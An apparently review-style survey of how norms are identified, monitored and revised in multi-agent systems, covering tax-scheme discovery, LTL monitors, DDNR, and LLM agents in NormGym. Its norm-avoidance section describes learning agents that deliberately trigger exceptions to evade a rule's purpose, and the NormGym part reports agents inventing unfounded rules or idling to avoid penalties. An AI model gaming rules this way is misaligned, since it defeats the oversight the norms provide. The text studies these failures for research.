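Here W_uv is the similarity between cases u and v. If a case has three equally similar neighbours with scores of −1, −1 and 0.5, its score becomes −0.5. Cases with scores near zero are the most worth asking about, and the search for a rule uses only cases with scores far enough from zero.

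The objective of that search is:

max_{g ∈ G} μ_g(Γ) − μ_g(Γᶜ)

G is the grammar, Γ is the set of non-compliant sequences, Γᶜ is the set of compliant ones, and μ_g counts how many members of a set the expression g covers. Suppose one expression covers 18 non-compliant sequences and 3 compliant ones, and another covers 20 and 12. The first scores 18 − 3 = 15 and the second scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the program selects the first even though it covers two fewer non-compliant sequences. Nobody has a full list of either set, so the program estimates both counts from the labelled cases. Cranefield and Dhiman also search a grammar, but they sample expressions according to posterior probability.

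The expert can reject an expression that is too complicated to analyse or that blocks every route to the goal. The loop ends when the cases include no known violations.

The agent in this loop only supplies possible violations, and the norm comes from the expert's rulings on them. The agent does not follow the norm, and its behaviour is not evidence of what the norm is. Once the expert accepts a rule, the system enforces it by regimentation.

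### Two forbidden areas on a grid

Fratrič and colleagues describe the tax scheme but run the loop on an 8-by-8 grid instead, which an agent crosses from one corner to another. Walls represent the explicit rules. An implicit rule forbids two further areas, which the agent can still enter. The agent loses 0.1 points per move and earns 50 for reaching the goal. The forbidden squares carry no extra reward, so the agent enters them only when they lie on the best route.

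The agent finds its route by Q-learning over 1,000 practice runs. It then follows the route 50 times, making a random move 10 per cent of the time, while the program records the squares it visits. At the start, only the first and last squares are labelled, both as compliant. The expert answers five questions per iteration, each about one square. Labels spread between squares up to 1.5 units apart, which links each square to the eight around it. Squares with scores above 0.65 or below −0.65 enter the search.

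The grammar contains only rectangles, each given by two opposite corners:

{(x, y) | x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂, y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂}

To discourage large rectangles that include squares of unknown status, the program multiplies each score by the rectangle's area to the power −0.25. A rectangle of 16 squares therefore keeps half its score.

In the run that Fratrič and colleagues illustrate, the first iteration closed off one forbidden area and the second closed off the other. There were no violations in the third, so the loop ended. The learned rectangles covered most of the forbidden squares. A few stayed open, but no profitable route passed through them, so this agent had no reason to enter them. An agent with a different start or goal might enter them, and Fratrič and colleagues say that a learned norm is valid only for the start and end states used to learn it.

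The method can fail when the randomly chosen questions fall on uninformative squares, leaving some profitable forbidden routes open. Fratrič and colleagues think success depends mainly on the quality of the questions, but they do not report a success rate or compare their way of choosing questions with a simpler one. Fifteen questions is also a lot for 64 squares, since an expert could label the whole grid with about four times as many.

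The grid leaves out what makes the tax scheme hard. A route breaks the implicit rule exactly when it enters a forbidden square, so the expert can judge one square at a time, and each rectangle translates into a simple LTL formula:

G ¬(x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ ∧ y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂)

A rule against the tax scheme has to describe a combination of payments and the absence of a direct licence, because no single step is the violation. A formula could list the three payments that carry the royalties from Portugal to Bermuda, but it would miss a version with one more company between Irish company B and the Dutch company. The grammar would need a way to describe chains of payments of any length.

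### Profit, similarity and the judge

The method needs a utility function that describes what the violator wants. For a tax scheme, this is profit minus costs, but Fratrič and colleagues add that it should include the risk of detection and the expected actions of others. *A Compression and Simulation-Based Approach to Fraud Discovery* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that the method requires complex models of the environment and the fraudulent agent.

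The risk of detection also changes as the authorities learn. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) simulates this by letting tax schemes and audit rules evolve against each other. In one known scheme, a taxpayer sells a share in a hotel-owning partnership from one entity he controls to another, for a promissory note that nobody intends to pay. This raises what the hotel cost him on paper, which cuts his taxable gain from $79 to nothing when the hotel is sold. When no audit rule could detect this scheme, it emerged in 34 of 100 runs. Many runs went through cycles in which a new scheme spread until the audits adapted to detect it. In a real example from the paper, auditors changed their procedures to detect a US tax shelter called BOSS, but the new procedures did not catch a variant known as "Son of BOSS".

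Fratrič and colleagues' loop partly allows for this, because the agent searches again after each new rule, but the agent's utility function stays the same. If detection became more likely, camouflage could increase profit, and the simplest version of the scheme would no longer be the most profitable.

Spreading labels works only if violations form clusters of similar cases. Fratrič and colleagues cite studies of fraud, including one by Hemberg and colleagues, to support this assumption. But in their own tax example, the compliant version shares eleven of its twelve steps with the original scheme (92 per cent), while the version that disguises the violation with a dummy company shares eleven of its fourteen (79 per cent). A measure based on the proportion of shared steps would therefore rate the compliant version as closer to the scheme than the disguised violation. Fratrič and colleagues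 call the reliance on similarity the framework's main weakness and suggest learning the similarity measure from data.

The expert's rulings must also be consistent. *Resilience, Reliability, and Coordination in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Cardoso, Logan and colleagues, 2022) describes settings where compliance is a matter of judgement and agents may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. The program prioritises such cases when choosing what to ask the expert. It then treats each answer as certain and applies it to similar cases, so with five questions per iteration, one unusual ruling could shift the boundary of the rule.

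Fratrič and colleagues chose the grammar for the grid test knowing that rectangles best described the forbidden areas. They point out that if the areas were circular, the same grammar would either miss violations or cover many compliant squares. Adding shapes to the grammar would help, but would also make the search larger. For an unknown tax scheme, nobody would know in advance which shapes, or which facts about companies, the rule needs.

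### Later work without a judge

*A simulation-driven approach to non-compliance* (2024), a doctoral thesis that uses the same kind of grid example, states that real cases need further generalisation. Two later papers replace the expert with a measurable test. In *Rules2Lab* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025), a learning agent tries to obtain sensitive information in a simulated data marketplace. A breach occurs when the agent's inferences are similar enough to the private data. Inductive logic programming then produces a norm that prevents such breaches.

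Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, return to the Double Irish–Dutch Sandwich and judge tax plans by their profit. They wrote selected company and tax laws as logical rules and had a program generate many plans for setting up a multinational company. They compared only plans that earned revenue in the same four countries, so differences in profit came from the legal structure. When they ranked the plans by profit, sharp drops separated them into groups, which suggested distinct schemes. The most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times per plan, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

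They then labelled every plan above a profit threshold as tax avoidance and searched for rules that covered those plans. Of the plans the rules covered, 83 per cent were above the threshold, and the rules covered about 67 per cent of all plans above it. (The paper lists 0.670 as specificity and 0.994 as sensitivity, but its combined score of 0.743 fits only if the two are swapped.) These figures imply that only about 4 per cent of plans were above the threshold, so the reported accuracy of 98 per cent is only slightly better than the 96 per cent or so that a program would achieve by calling every plan compliant.

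The learned rules can be hard for a legal expert to interpret, so the paper also presents their most informative parts as a diagram. The diagram shows the core of the scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda rents IP to a Dutch company, which rents it on to others. But the search was easier because it could use only facts about who owned, managed and rented what, and because the countries of the main companies were fixed in advance.

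Using a profit threshold takes fewer resources than using a judge, but the rule then describes plans that save a lot of tax, some of which a judge might allow. The paper leaves changes to the law to human policymakers.

Writing the explicit rules was another obstacle. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* found that even larger language models could not translate legal conditions into code reliably enough. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) calls this translation costly and instead tests whether language models can find and check tax strategies in ordinary language. Translation has since become much more practical. *Law And Order* (2026) automatically turned US tax forms and instructions into more than 10,000 lines of code in Lean, a language for programs and proofs, and tested the result on tax returns that accountants had written separately. An implicit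 rule has no text to translate, so finding one still requires judged cases or a substitute for them.

### Several agents

Fratrič and colleagues state that their framework is "not applicable in multi-agent settings", whether the agents cooperate or compete. The tax scheme involves several companies, but they all serve one owner, so a single utility function is enough. If other actors influence the outcome, the 2023 paper suggests treating their actions as chance events and maximising expected utility. That is reasonable while the other actors behave stably, but agents that are still learning change their behaviour. The two 2025 papers also have only one agent or owner looking for an advantage.

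According to the 2023 paper, multi-agent learning should help with the first step, finding profitable behaviour, but turning a cooperative pattern into a formal expression that people can understand remains one of the most prominent challenges in norm identification. The paper presents the framework only as a possible starting point.

Suppose robots A and B in the charger fleet take turns at the charger. Each leaves within five steps of being full, as the cooperative norm requires, but the other always moves in before robot C can. Neither breaks a written norm, but together they defeat the purpose of the rule about leaving. An expert who saw only A's trace would find nothing wrong, so an extension would need the expert to judge joint traces.

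The program would also have to vary the actions of both robots. If A left the charger earlier, B might respond by arriving earlier, so changing A's actions alone could produce a trace that would never occur. The choice of utility function is also no longer obvious, because the arrangement benefits A and B but harms C. If the expert ruled against the arrangement, the written rule would still have to specify which robot must give way, and when.

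## Checking behaviour against norms and revising them

Once someone has written a norm as a formula, a program can check behaviour against it. The recorded behaviour can also show that the norm itself needs changing, for example if a fleet of robots obeys a rule perfectly but still runs short of charged robots.

### One trace through the five-step norm

The cooperative charger norm requires robot A to leave within five steps if it is full and another robot is waiting. The table follows A through two visits to the charger:

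| Step | What happens | Status of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is charging and B is waiting | No obligation, because A is not full |
| 2 | A is full and B is waiting | The obligation starts, with step 7 as the deadline |
| 3–4 | A stays and B waits | Pending |
| 5 | A leaves | Met |
| 6–20 | B charges, then A returns and charges | No obligation |
| 21 | A is full and C is waiting | The obligation starts, with step 26 as the deadline |
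| 24 | C gives up and goes away | Still pending |
| 26 | A is still at the charger | Violated |

Under the formula, steps 3 and 4 each start a further obligation with a later deadline, because A is still full and B is still waiting. A's departure at step 5 meets all of them, so a checker needs to store only the earliest deadline. C's departure at step 24 changes nothing. In a survey in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Alechina, Dastani and Logan likewise keep an obligation in force until the agent meets or violates it, even if the condition that triggered it no longer holds.

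Some norms need more than two verdicts. The survey discusses a rule against collecting personal data without a court's authorisation, under which destroying the data unread makes up for the offence. Collecting medical data without authorisation has no such remedy. A critic had argued that LTL leads to paradoxes with rules like these, but Alechina, Dastani and Logan blame a translation that treated "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They use three formulas to separate full compliance, violations that the offender makes up for, and outright violations. The third is:

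F (¬court ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed)))

This is true if, at some point without authorisation, someone collects medical data, or collects personal data that nobody goes on to destroy.

### Recorded, running and possible behaviour

A monitor checks a system while it runs, so it has only the beginning of a trace. The Journal of Applied Logics survey describes monitors with three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the norm, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the table, the verdict is "inconclusive" through step 25 and becomes "violated" at step 26. No monitor could ever report this norm as satisfied, because A might overstay on a later visit.

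A general method turns any LTL formula into a finite-state machine that gives each verdict as early as possible. In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The machine for the charger norm needs only seven states: one for no obligation, five to count down the remaining steps, and one for a violation.

Model checking tests every run that a model of the system allows. For LTL, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, but only linearly with the number of states in the model. For ATL, the time is polynomial in both. The number of states is often the larger obstacle, since each robot added to the fleet multiplies it.

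Agents are able to break norms, so a model of everything the robots could physically do will always contain violations. Model checking is more useful for testing whether the robots' actual programs ever break the norm, or whether the system meets its objective once sanctions or regimentation are in place. For robots trained by trial and error, the model has to include their current policies, so the result may no longer hold after further training.

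### What a partial view can reveal

A monitor that observes only part of the state can prove a violation only if every full trace consistent with its observations breaks the norm. Suppose a camera shows which robots are at the charger and which are waiting, but not their battery levels, so a robot that stays may still be charging. If charging never takes more than 60 steps, however, a robot still plugged in 65 steps after arriving, with another waiting throughout, must have broken the norm. The monitor can therefore enforce a 65-step limit without flagging a compliant robot, but it will miss a robot that fills up in 20 steps and stays for another 40.

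Conversely, a monitor that sees the batteries and the charger but not the queue can confirm that a robot complied if the robot left within five steps of becoming full. It can never prove a violation, because it can't tell whether another robot was waiting.

As Dell'Anna and colleagues recount, Alechina, Dastani and Logan showed in 2014 how to construct a substitute norm that lets an imperfect monitor detect as many violations of the original norm as possible. Sanctions can follow only observed violations, so robots that learn from sanctions might learn the substitute, a 65-step limit, instead of the original five-step norm. An observer who inferred the norm from the robots' behaviour would then infer the substitute too.

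### Why an exact norm is hard to find

Checking a trace against a norm is fast, but finding a norm that separates good traces from bad is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) proves this by translating another hard problem, 3SAT, into traces. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

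For prohibitions, the translation uses a state s that triggers the norm and a state t that the norm forbids. Each variable x also has two states, u and v. Treating u as a deadline means that x is true, and treating v as a deadline means that x is false. The traces then impose the rules of the 3SAT problem:

| Trace | Label | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| (s, t) | bad | With s alone and t alone labelled good, s must be the condition and t the forbidden state |
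| (s, v, u, t) | good | At least one of u and v is a deadline |
| (s, v, t, s, u, t) | bad | u and v are not both deadlines |
| (s, u₁, u₂, v₃, t) | good | The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" is true |

In good traces that contain both s and t, a deadline must fall between them, since otherwise the trace would violate the prohibition. A few more good traces stop u and v from serving as the condition or the forbidden state. A prohibition that separates the traces therefore exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. A fast way to find such prohibitions would also solve 3SAT quickly.

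A similar proof covers obligations. Minimal revision, the problem of finding a separating norm within a given distance of an existing one, is also NP-complete. It cannot be easier in general than the original problem, because the two are identical when the permitted distance is large enough to include every norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove the same for sets of norms. A set never needs more norms than there are bad traces, because a single norm is enough to rule out any one bad trace.

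### Weakening, strengthening and altering a norm

Because an exact answer can be so hard to find, Dell'Anna and colleagues also developed a faster method that looks for a better norm, not a perfect one. Their program, DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision), starts with a prohibition that is already in force and a set of traces labelled by whether each one helped the system's objective. For example, a car that has reached kilometre 2 of a highway may not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7. The program can change any of the three parts:

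| Part of the norm | Original | A weaker version | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | cars, from km 2 | cars, from km 3 | cars and trucks, from km 2 |
| Forbidden state | over 70 km/h | over 80 km/h | over 60 km/h |
| Deadline | km 7 | km 5 | km 9 |

Weakening makes the norm forbid fewer behaviours, and strengthening makes it forbid more. Alteration can do both, for example by lowering the limit to 60 km/h but ending it at kilometre 5.

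The program takes its new values from the traces. To weaken the speed limit, it proposes some of the speeds reached on journeys that broke the limit. To strengthen the limit, it uses journeys that complied. In the experiments, it considered at most eight values of each kind, those closest to the current norm. It then selects the candidate with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces that are either good and allowed or bad and forbidden.

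### A simulated highway

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a 10-kilometre highway with cars and trucks. Three quarters of the vehicles obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it and drove as fast as they could. A journey was labelled good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's CO₂ emissions never reached 100 grams per second. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria.

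There were 100 simulations, each with 1,500 journeys and a randomly chosen speed norm. The baseline picked one of DDNR's candidates at random. The original norms had an average accuracy of 54 per cent, and the revised norms did as follows:

| Type of revision | Random candidate | Most accurate candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | 52% | 56% |
| Strengthening | 51% | 75% |
| Alteration | 51% | 78% |

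Weakening helped little because most of the original norms were already too weak. Selecting candidates by accuracy made much more difference to the other two types of revision. Among the strengthened norms, for example, a random candidate wrongly forbade a further 25 per cent of all journeys, compared with 3 per cent for the most accurate one.

A minority of the runs account for much of the improvement. Alteration raised accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, but the median gain was 10 points, and strengthening produced no gain in at least half the runs. The largest gain was 88 points, which is possible only if most journeys were bad and the original norm had allowed them. In such a run, a norm that forbids almost everything can be very accurate.

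High accuracy can therefore mislead the designer. Dell'Anna and colleagues give the example of a speed limit so low that it causes a traffic jam. Every vehicle complies, but every journey is slow and therefore bad. DDNR can then propose only stricter norms, even though the designer may need to raise the limit. The experiments measured how well the revised norms sorted recorded journeys, not how traffic flowed under those norms.

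A norm also changes the behaviour recorded in the next set of traces. On journeys held back from the same simulations, the revised norms were 78 per cent accurate, compared with 53 per cent for the originals. On new journeys with no norm in force, accuracy fell to 59 per cent for the revised norms and 50 per cent for the originals.

Dell'Anna and colleagues also revised pairs of norms, one about speed and one about the distance between vehicles. Revising each norm separately raised their average accuracy from 50 to 74 per cent. When they chose the two norms together, more good journeys complied with both (695 out of 1,500, compared with 641), but so did more bad ones (355, compared with 207).

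Some errors would remain no matter how long the program searched. A vehicle's emissions depend on its acceleration as well as its speed, so a speed limit alone cannot separate all the good journeys from the bad. Individual journeys are also hard to label for traffic jams, because a jam is a property of the whole road.

Contradictory labels are less of a problem for DDNR than for an exact search. If ten trucks drive in the same way and nine of the journeys are labelled good, a norm that forbids this behaviour gets one label right and nine wrong, so DDNR will tend to choose another. In principle, DDNR could therefore use noisy sanctions as labels and help to identify a norm that agents already enforce. Dell'Anna and colleagues left experiments with contradictory labels to future work.

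### Norms that a program writes to prevent conflicts

On-line norm synthesis creates norms while the system runs. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues, Morales and colleagues developed algorithms in which a central program adds norms when agents' behaviour leads to an undesired state. For example, if two robots collided at the charger, the program might forbid a robot to approach while another is approaching from the left. After a collision with a robot coming from the right, it might add the same rule for that side and later replace both with a single norm.

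LION, an algorithm that Morales and colleagues published in 2015, is designed to restrict agents as little as possible. It keeps a graph of which norms generalise which others and uses it to find more liberal norms. LION's norms forbid an action in a particular state rather than a pattern of behaviour over time.

The program writes the norms itself, so it does not need to infer them from behaviour. It also writes them to suit the designer's objective, so self-interested agents may have little reason to follow them. In later work, Morales and colleagues addressed this by simulating evolution to find norms that remain stable among agents with their own payoffs. This requires knowing enough about the agents and their goals to simulate them.

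### Exceptions that an agent creates on purpose

A learning agent can satisfy a formula and still defeat the norm's purpose. The charger norm with an exception, G ((charging ∧ ¬overheating) → ¬unplug), allows a robot to unplug an overheating rival. A robot competing for the charger could block its rival's air vents, wait for it to overheat and then unplug it, and a compliance checker would find no violation.

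Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. The tax scheme also defeated a law's purpose through permitted steps, but Alcaraz focuses on agents that deliberately trigger an exception. In one version of Pac-Man, for example, the agent may not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Since eating ghosts also earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

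Using an exception to a norm is not always a way of avoiding the norm. A car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route. An agent may also trigger an exception while pursuing a separate, legitimate goal that it could not reach otherwise. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for an exception if the agent chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

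The proposed remedies have the agent learn separate estimates of future violations, non-compliance and reward. The agent ranks these estimates strictly, so no amount of reward can make up for a worse result on a higher-ranked one. Alcaraz compared three versions with an agent that only maximises reward:

| Method | Priorities, in order | Correct cases out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | reward | 1 |
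| Lex | fewest violations, least use of exceptions the agent caused, reward | 4 |
| Lex-C | as Lex, but with goals reached and overall compliance ahead of reward | 5 |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but excusing exceptions caused on the way to another goal | 6 |

In one case, a tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. To maximise its reward, the tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. With any of the three remedies, it leaves on schedule.

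Each case has only a few states, and every action has a fixed result. Together the cases cover the combinations of circumstances that Alcaraz's definition distinguishes. They therefore show that Alcaraz's methods implement the definition, but not how well the methods would work in a large or unpredictable environment. The right answer is also debatable in the case that Lex-C misses, where an agent shares energy with its neighbours and so gains an excuse to buy more.

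Each case has a single learning agent. Alcaraz notes that several agents could create exceptions for one another. Robot A could block C's air vents so that B is allowed to unplug C, and B would then be using an exception it was not responsible for creating. A method that checks each agent's responsibility separately would miss this.

### Tracing violations through a network

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, tries to find out which agents are responsible when harmful patterns develop among many learners. Designers first declare what counts as a violation, such as too much inequality. A harmful "emergent norm" is then a persistent pattern of violations that no agent's policy explicitly contains. The proposed system has four stages:

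1. *Record.* Each agent adds its actions and rewards to a log that is hard to tamper with.
2. *Detect.* A running total S rises when a measured quantity Z stays above its normal level μ by more than a margin δ. At each step, S becomes max(0, S + Z − μ − δ), and the system raises an alarm when S passes a threshold.
3. *Attribute.* Statistical tests link earlier events to later ones that they help to predict. Each chain of links from an agent to the violation has a weight of 0.8 to the power of its length, and an agent's responsibility is its share of the total weight.
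4. *Intervene.* The system reduces the rewards of the most responsible agents, adds a patch to their policies that blocks forbidden actions, or restricts their communication.

Suppose inequality is normally 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5. If inequality rises to 0.35 and stays there, S grows by 0.10 per step and the alarm sounds at the sixth step. If one agent is one link from the violation and another is two links away, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64, so they bear 56 and 44 per cent of the responsibility.

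Alqithami ran 87,480 simulations of two games, one about sharing a limited resource and one about contributing to a common fund, with up to 100 agents in the main experiments. The system led to fewer violations than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 96 per cent of 324 settings. The median reduction was 11.9 per cent, and total welfare hardly changed. When a tenth of the agents were adversarial, the system ranked the right agent as most responsible 97 per cent of the time.

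Tests of the separate parts show where the improvement came from. These are the results for ten agents in the resource game:

| Version | Violations | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 52% | 12.90 |
| Detection only | 52% | 12.90 |
| Reduced rewards only | 52% | 12.90 |
| Policy patches only | 41% | 12.92 |
| Full system | 41% | 12.92 |
| Fixed guard that blocks every forbidden action | 0% | 13.00 |

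Detecting violations and reducing rewards made no difference by themselves, and patches alone did as well as the full system. Without attribution, the full system brought no improvement, probably because the patches then had no targets. The fixed guard, a form of regimentation, did better on both measures. In this game the designers already knew exactly which requests to block, so there was little need to trace responsibility. With 100 agents, the violation rate was still 63 per cent under the full system, compared with 71 per cent for PPO alone.

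Alqithami also derives an upper limit on the long-run share of violations, αH/(λH − g), where α is the target rate of false alarms, H is the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ is the penalty per step and g is the most that an adversary can gain. Alqithami states that the share stays below 100 per cent whenever the penalty exceeds the gain. But with the paper's settings of α = 0.05 and H = 25, αH is 1.25, so the limit is below 100 per cent only if the total penalty, λH, exceeds the gain by more than 1.25.

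Designers declare the violations in advance, so the system does not infer any rules. If robots A and B shut C out by taking turns at the charger, a declared limit on inequality could trigger an alarm, and the responsibility scores might point to both robots. An engineer would still have to work out that A and B were taking turns.

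## Language-model agents entering communities with hidden norms

A large language model can describe a rule in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a list of candidate rules or a grammar for building them. *NormGym* tests whether such models can also find the right rule. A newcomer controlled by a language model joins a simulated community with a hidden norm and has to work out the norm while doing its own task.

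### Fifty arbitrary norms

Each community occupies a small grid that represents a place such as a café, a bank or a library. Its six to ten agents, each in one of three shirt colours, go to a counter, a seat or some other spot and then leave. The researchers made the norms arbitrary, like the silly rules of Köster and colleagues, so that a model could not recall them from its training data. The 50 norms fall into four families:

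| Family | Norms | Example | LTL for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | No agent may leave through the left door. | G ¬leaveLeft |
| Procedure | 11 | No agent may move on two turns in a row. | G (move → X ¬move) |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one cell to the left and then runs straight back from the counter. | G (queueing → inPlace) |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may occupy a marked zone. | G (enter → empty) |

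(The formulas are translations for comparison. Here *inPlace* means that the agent is in its correct cell of the queue, and *empty* means that no other agent is in the zone.)

The 27 coordination and allocation norms are competitive norms, which govern rivalry between agents. All 16 coordination norms set how agents queue for a counter that several of them want to use. The allocation norms limit who may share a zone, reserve seats or doors for particular shirt colours, or set the order in which agents fill the seats. The allocation norms about doors settle little competition, since many agents can leave through the same door in turn. Some access norms also close seats or doors, but to everyone. None of the 50 norms requires an agent to contribute to a joint result, so the test does not cover cooperative norms.

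### Learning for 200 steps, then acting on the result

The learning phase lasts 200 steps and takes place in the café. At each step the newcomer receives an image of the scene and a text listing the agents' positions. It then moves or waits, and writes down its current belief about the norm with a confidence between 0 and 1. It earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks it for one step. The other agents are scripted. Most obey the norm, but at least one ignores it so that the newcomer can see others receive sanctions.

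The newcomer's final belief then stays fixed for six new episodes of up to 100 steps, three in the café and three in another place. The researchers arranged each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. If agents may not use the bottom door, for example, the newcomer has to sit near that door before leaving. An episode is a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violation.

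The table gives joint success in the café for each family and overall, and overall success in the other places:

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
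| Reinforcement learner, simple network | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Reinforcement learner, convolutional network | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

Most of the difficulty lay in finding the norm. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success in the café more than doubled. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7 per cent for reaching its goals, so most of its failures came from breaking the norm on the way.

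The human figure uses only the best attempt at each norm, so it shows that people can learn these norms but not how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, or about four attempts per norm.

Comparisons between families are also uncertain because a model's score for one family depends on only 11 to 16 beliefs. Each model went through the learning phase once per norm and used the resulting belief in all six episodes. The paper does not cover the newest models, so its scores do not show the limit of what language models can do.

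The reinforcement learners had much more practice, because the researchers trained a separate network on each norm for a million steps. Networks trained without penalties for collisions and violations completed nearly every task in the café, but usually broke the norm. Networks trained with the penalties waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. An observer who counted only violations would have rated these idle agents highly.

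Language models do much better with familiar norms. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models 30 short stories about norms such as not littering and knocking before entering a room. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, both older than the leading models in the table, answered questions about the stories with more than 96 per cent accuracy. People have written a great deal about littering, so a model can recognise that norm without inferring it from behaviour.

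### Learning from one's own sanctions

The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol score every belief from 1 to 7 by how well it matched the true norm. Thirty people checked a sample of these scores and agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then changed little, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

The newcomer's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others and their own violations.

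In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in this community brings an immediate sanction, so the first of these moves was enough to refute the belief, but the model kept it until it was sanctioned itself at step 96.

The prompt format may be part of the reason. The prompts record the newcomer's own sanctions in text, including up to five from before the ten most recent steps. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in the current image. To learn from other agents, a model has to notice that a cross is present or missing and connect this with a movement since the previous step. Testing a version that also listed other agents' sanctions in text would show how much the format matters.

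The models did more than copy what they saw. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded in every episode for six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. Its performance fell on two norms about forbidden doors. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way.

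Like the planning agents of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, the models inferred too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more. In its final beliefs, 43 per cent of the rules had no basis in the norm, and another 29 per cent repeated the task instructions. After learning one of the queueing norms, for example, it described the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Such false restrictions may only force the newcomer to take a detour, which joint success does not measure. This may be why Claude Opus 5 still had the highest score despite its many unfounded rules.

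### Training for the task

The researchers also tried to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, to learn norms better. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, with no family of norms appearing in both sets. Before training, its joint success on the 17 test norms was zero.

| Training exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success after training |
|---|---|---|
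| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose an efficient move that complies | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move complies | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge them | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model became much better at each exercise, but this helped little when it had to learn a norm and act on it. The best result was seven successful episodes out of 51 (13.7 per cent). Even after training, the model's beliefs hardly changed when it saw other agents comply or receive sanctions. Larger models might benefit more, and the researchers list this model's size as a limitation.

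### Norms that someone announces

In an earlier test, *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) simulated an orchard where named chieftains announce at each step which fruit everyone should harvest. The other agents follow just one chieftain or ignore them all, and they criticise anyone who does otherwise. The newcomer has to learn only which chieftain, if any, has authority, because the announcements state which fruit to harvest.

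The "normative module" extends an agent that runs on GPT-4. For each action it considers, the agent predicts whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. An algorithm then reduces the weight of any chieftain whose judgement differs from the community's. For example, if each difference halved the weight, a chieftain who differed three times would keep one eighth of the original weight.

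In one experiment, the other agents ignored the only chieftain. The newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain when only one other agent was present, but almost never when there were five. Without the module, the newcomer frequently obeyed the chieftain even though nobody else did. In another experiment, the other agents followed one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module harvested the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit. Sarkar and colleagues ran only three trials per setting.

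In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, the agents write the norms. They play ten villagers who fish in a shared lake, and each chooses an effort between 0 and 1 in every round. They can see one another's efforts and payoffs and may punish one another. Each villager then proposes a policy and votes, and everyone receives the text of the winning policy for the next round. Nobody tells the villagers how their effort affects the fish stock. A run ends when the stock collapses, a villager starves or 50 rounds have passed.

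To test what helped villages last, the researchers removed voting, information about other villagers' success, or both. Villages with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those with only the information lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. The overall average of 21.0 implies that villages with both lasted about 23 rounds, slightly less than those with only voting. The researchers suggest that copying successful neighbours can make a village less stable when its members start out selfish.

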